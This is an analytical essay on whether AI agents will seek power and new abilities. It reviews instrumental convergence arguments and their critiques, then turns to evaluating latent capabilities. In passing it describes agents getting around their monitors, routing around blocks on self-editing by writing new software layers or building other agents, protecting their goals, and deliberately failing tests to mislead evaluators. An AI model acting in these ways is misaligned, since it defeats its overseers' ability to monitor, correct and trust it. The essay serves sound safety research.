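Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalises the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include survival, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Cognitive enhancement and better technology are close to second-order power, since a cleverer agent can usually learn more and a better-equipped one can try more things. Bostrom adds that we may be able to predict that an agent will pursue such things, but not how. A very intelligent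 agent might use methods nobody has thought of, perhaps even undiscovered physical phenomena.

Neither argument requires the agent to be powerful already, and a weak agent can have more reason to search than a strong one. Suppose one chess program wins 20 per cent of its games and another wins 95 per cent. Each could skip 100 games to look for a better method, with a 20 per cent chance of finding one that halves the share of games it fails to win. That would raise the first program's win rate to 60 per cent and the second's to 97.5 per cent.

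| Program | Wins given up during the search | Expected extra wins per 100 later games | Later games needed to repay the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins 20% | 20 | 8 | 250 |
| Wins 95% | 95 | 0.5 | 19,000 |

The weak program loses less by searching and has more room to improve. It needs only rough estimates of how likely it is to find a better method and how much that method would help, not the details of the method itself.

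But weak agents are often bad at searching, too. If the weak program had only a 1 per cent chance of success, it would need 5,000 later games to make up for the search. Bostrom similarly concedes that agents without the technology to acquire or use resources efficiently may often find that getting more isn't worth the effort. The agents with the strongest incentive are therefore those whose second-order power is high compared with their first-order power, because they can do little now but are good at finding things out.

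The agent also has to suspect there is something to find. Ruth has no reason to move the wardrobe if she has never wondered what is behind it. Language models probably meet this condition in a general way, since their training text contains a lot about practice, tools and software upgrades.

### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the link between power and incentives more precise. He defines a *lottery* as a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An agent's plan determines which lottery it faces, and the agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

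Suppose again that Ruth has one attempt at her three-digit safe, and that all that matters is whether it ends up open or shut. Without the combination, she can give it any chance of opening from 0 to 1 in 1,000, depending on whether she tries. After she reads the combination on the slip of paper under the drawer, she can give it any chance from 0 to 1. Her new set of lotteries contains the old one and more, so finding the combination has increased her power.

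The slip helps her only if she wants the safe open, but it does no harm if she wants it shut. Tarsney proves a general version of this for agents that maximise expected utility, which means they choose the lottery with the best average result by their own standards. He assumes we know almost nothing about such an agent's goals except that it isn't indifferent between everything. We have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another, and we can't rule out any set of preferences. If one option offers all the lotteries that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing power might come close to extending an agent's options in this way, because they help with so many goals.

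Tarsney applies the argument to information. An agent can always ignore free information and do what it would have done anyway, so the information can't remove any of the agent's lotteries and may add some. The same holds for a cognitive improvement that lets the agent learn more from evidence it already has.

The same reasoning applies to abilities that an agent can't yet name. Suppose a search uses no resources, does no harm, and either gives the agent a new ability or leaves it where it started. An agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to lose by searching, even if it has no idea what it will find. Turner's point that a consistent planner doesn't expect to gain power doesn't change this, because the planner's estimate of its power already includes the search and would fall if the search became unavailable.

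Real searches carry risks, and Tarsney shows that an agent may accept some risk to reach a more powerful position. Suppose an agent's best plan is worth 0.5 to it, a new ability would raise this to 0.7, and a disaster would be worth 0. If the agent is sure to get the ability unless disaster strikes, it should accept a risk of up to about 29 per cent. If it has only a 10 per cent chance of finding anything, it should accept less than 4 per cent, because nine times out of ten it will have taken the risk for nothing. Agents searching for unknown abilities should therefore usually be more cautious than agents pursuing a known one. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explored everything would eventually destroy or incapacitate itself.

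### When more power isn't more attractive

Tarsney also finds limits to how much his results predict. One concerns abilities that differ only in which outcomes they affect. Suppose an agent can accept a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Alternatively, it can choose between two lotteries that favour B:

| Option | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
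| Single lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Choice, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Choice, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we don't know an agent's goals, we shouldn't expect it to favor the second option, even though that option seems to give more power. With the names of A and B swapped, the second option contains the single lottery plus another one. But an agent that prefers A to B will take the single lottery, an agent that prefers B to A will take the choice between two lotteries, and the two preferences are equally likely.

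Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine with equal chances of about 11 per cent. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, which leaves the others with about 8 per cent each. An agent that wants only to avoid one terrible outcome prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 25 per cent instead of 11.

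Acquiring new abilities usually involves trade-offs, because time spent on one isn't available for another. An agent afraid of one disaster might look for ways to protect itself, while one with a single great ambition might look for abilities that help achieve it. Both have reason to extend their abilities, but we can't infer from that which abilities they will look for, or which are dangerous.

The prediction is stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents with such a chance would find it attractive unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. Bostrom similarly thinks cognitive enhancement would be extremely valuable to an agent that has very ambitious goals and could become the first superintelligence. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively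 little from the convergence results in a world with many competing agents, where none can hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky.

An agent doesn't always gain power at someone else's expense. In one of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends orders a pizza, and they are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. An AI system can usually learn to translate Turkish without reducing anyone's power, but learning to get around its monitors reduces the power of the people overseeing it.

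### What it costs to search

An ability can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of seeking it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. In another of his examples, an AI agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind or develop new technology would delay the delivery.

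The chess programs have the same problem in a ten-game match, which is too short for even the weak program's search to be worthwhile. Discounting can have a similar effect, because an agent that cares little about the future gains little from abilities it will use later. Bostrom mentions this, and adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. His example of a declining need for intelligence is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

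A modest goal limits an AI agent's incentive to acquire resources only if the agent also has some reason to stop, such as a deadline or a preference for using few resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less than the last, but an expected-utility maximiser would continue as long as checking had no relevant drawback and no other action had higher expected utility. The agent delivering milk is different because delay lowers its utility.

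Gallow also disagrees with Tarsney about how general the incentive is. He draws an agent's desires at random, treating all possible worlds alike, and asks which acts those desires would favour. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. When there are three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The effect is modest in one of his three-act examples, where the probabilities of choosing each act are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, because the agent doesn't know what it will choose once it is cleverer.

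Gallow finds a bias towards acts that give the agent more choices later. A search for unknown abilities therefore attracts such agents because it may lead to more choices, but puts them off because its results are uncertain. Gallow adds that more choices aren't always welcome, since they take longer to think about and other agents may resent someone who has too many.

Much of the disagreement is about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and his result about information assumes that the information is free. Gallow thinks it is more realistic to let an agent care about the choices themselves. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to take time off to get better at it.

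Comparing acts two at a time can also hide a shared first step. Suppose Ruth will choose one of ten projects, and nine of them require her to learn Turkish first. Comparing the projects in pairs shows only that they are equally likely, but there is a 90 per cent chance that she will start by learning Turkish. If many plans available to AI agents begin with acquiring the same ability, we can expect many agents to acquire it, even if we can't predict any agent's whole plan. We can't determine from decision theory alone whether their plans overlap in this way, because that depends on the agents' goals and surroundings.

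### Changing without losing one's goals

Self-improvement has a special risk, which Omohundro emphasises as much as the benefits. If a change subtly alters an agent's goals, the agent may spend the rest of its existence doing things it would have considered bad before the change. For example, a faulty change or a malicious suggestion might lead a book-loving agent to burn books. Omohundro therefore expects agents to study themselves and clarify their goals before changing anything important.

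How much the risk of changing its own goals holds an agent back depends on the kind of ability it is looking for. Writing a program to find routes through a maze doesn't change the agent's weights, so it is unlikely to change what the agent wants. Retraining the weights is riskier, and the agent may not be able to check the result. An agent that wanted to protect its goals would have reason to start with notes, tools and outside help, and to put off changing its weights until it understood them better. Building a successor is also risky, because the successor might not share the agent's goals.

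Bostrom describes some exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win others' trust, for example by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent. The argument also assumes that the agent has stable goals and cares about keeping them, which may not be true of every AI system.

### What the theorems leave out

Even an agent that wants new abilities may not want them enough to be a danger to humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

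- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last of these, and Thorstad doesn't think the usual arguments establish it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, an AI agent might look for better ways to prove theorems without being willing to harm anyone to find them.

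Turner and colleagues show that keeping options open is the best policy for most ways of reshuffling an agent's rewards. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about the agents people will actually build. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. That person's upbringing and capacity to learn made the swapped values unlikely.

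In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls a related weakness *designer neutrality*. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people are likely to make. He also describes the *wise fool problem*, in which someone arguing for AI risk treats an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't.

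Second-order power gives Thorstad some support here, because an agent that can acquire almost any ability can presumably also get better at understanding what people value. But according to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is true, a fast learner could come to understand morality perfectly and still not care about it. Thorstad replies that anyone who claims AI agents will be so badly motivated has to argue for it rather than assume it.

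Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike this than to like it, so on balance it may still lean towards power. This reply works only if we know that little. Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random, and he is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe.

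Thorstad also asks whether a threat would survive simple technical fixes. Second-order power makes this harder to judge, because a fix that works against an agent's present abilities may fail against those it acquires later. Omohundro gives two examples. If developers stop a system from editing its own code, it might write a new layer of software on top and improve that instead. If they make it averse to changing itself, it might build another agent to do the work. He considers it hopeless to prevent self-improvement by blocking one route after another.

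That conclusion assumes the system is intelligent and powerful enough to find the remaining routes. A model with fixed weights, no storage and no way to run programs has very few of these routes, however much it might gain from them. An agent with a good reason to search may also still search badly. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' research agents gave up on promising ideas with more than half of their model budget unused.

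Very little of the argument about incentives therefore holds for every agent. If an agent maximises expected utility and cares only about outcomes, it can't expect to lose by gaining an ability, provided it gives up nothing to get it and its goals and surroundings otherwise stay the same. To predict that a particular AI system will search for new abilities, we also need to know how long it expects to benefit, what it would have to give up to search, whether it can protect its goals and what else it cares about. We can't predict that the search will be dangerous without knowing how far it would go.

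### Testing what a system could do

Evaluators have the more immediate problem of deciding how much effort to put into getting a system to succeed. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between how well a system does on a particular test and how well it could do with better prompting, tools or further training. Evaluators can measure only the part of this gap that they manage to close.

Better harnesses roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, without changing either model's weights. Anyone who relied on the lower scores would have underestimated both models.

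Evaluators can't solve this by adding a fixed safety margin. The harness that tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score added only 10 percentage points to o3-mini's. A 10-point margin would have been just enough for o3-mini but far too small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody could have known this without trying the new harness.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1 per cent of the time may look harmless in a short test, but someone who can make hundreds of attempts and recognise a success will probably get one.

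A failed search for a hidden ability is evidence that the ability isn't there, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a latent ability and that, if it does, each week of work has a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. After ten weeks without success, they should still put the chance that it exists at 26 per cent. After thirty weeks, the figure is about 4 per cent. If they release the model after ten weeks and thousands of users start experimenting, somebody will probably find the ability if it is there.

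This estimate assumes the model isn't hiding anything. Thorstad notes that an agent with misaligned goals could have reason to deceive people about them. It might also have reason to fail a test on purpose, in which case ordinary prompting would reveal less than evaluators expected.

### Where to stop counting

Evaluators who count only what a system has already done will miss abilities that someone could unlock in an afternoon. But if they count everything it could ever do, the assessment will be useless for deciding which systems need safeguards. With enough data, time and computing power, developers could train a large enough network of random numbers into a leading AI model, so evaluators would have to give the random network the same danger rating as the finished model.

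A question about whether a model could gain a dangerous ability has to include a deadline, and should also include a budget and who is doing the work. "Could this model help someone attack a power station?" is too vague to test. Evaluators could make more progress with "Could a user with £1,000, a month and ordinary programming skills get this model to help attack a power station?" They might still get the answer wrong, but they would know what to try and when the result was out of date. A new tool or a cheaper training method could change the answer even if the model stayed the same.

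It also helps to separate abilities by who can unlock them, because different people would have to act to prevent it:

| Who can unlock the ability | Usual means | Ways to limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system itself, during use | Notes, programs it writes, other agents | Restrict and monitor its access to storage, tools and networks |
| Users | Better prompts, written skills, new tools, many attempts | Restrict accounts, tools and kinds of request |
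| Developers | Further training, a redesigned harness | Control who can start training, and test the result before release |

Only the first row directly concerns an agent that seeks power for itself. If a model would become dangerous after six months of training that only its developers can carry out, its own power is mostly passive. The developers still need to know about the danger, since they might do the training for other reasons or lose control of the weights. If the danger is misuse, the main concern is users, who can cause harm even with a model that has no goals.

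An ability can also move from one row to another without any change in the model. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can train it further, and the company can't take the weights back. If a company gives an agent a budget and permission to retrain copies of itself, the agent can do some of what only developers could do before. An agent that can't install a tool may still be able to ask its developers for one. If they nearly always agree, evaluators should test the agent with the tool.
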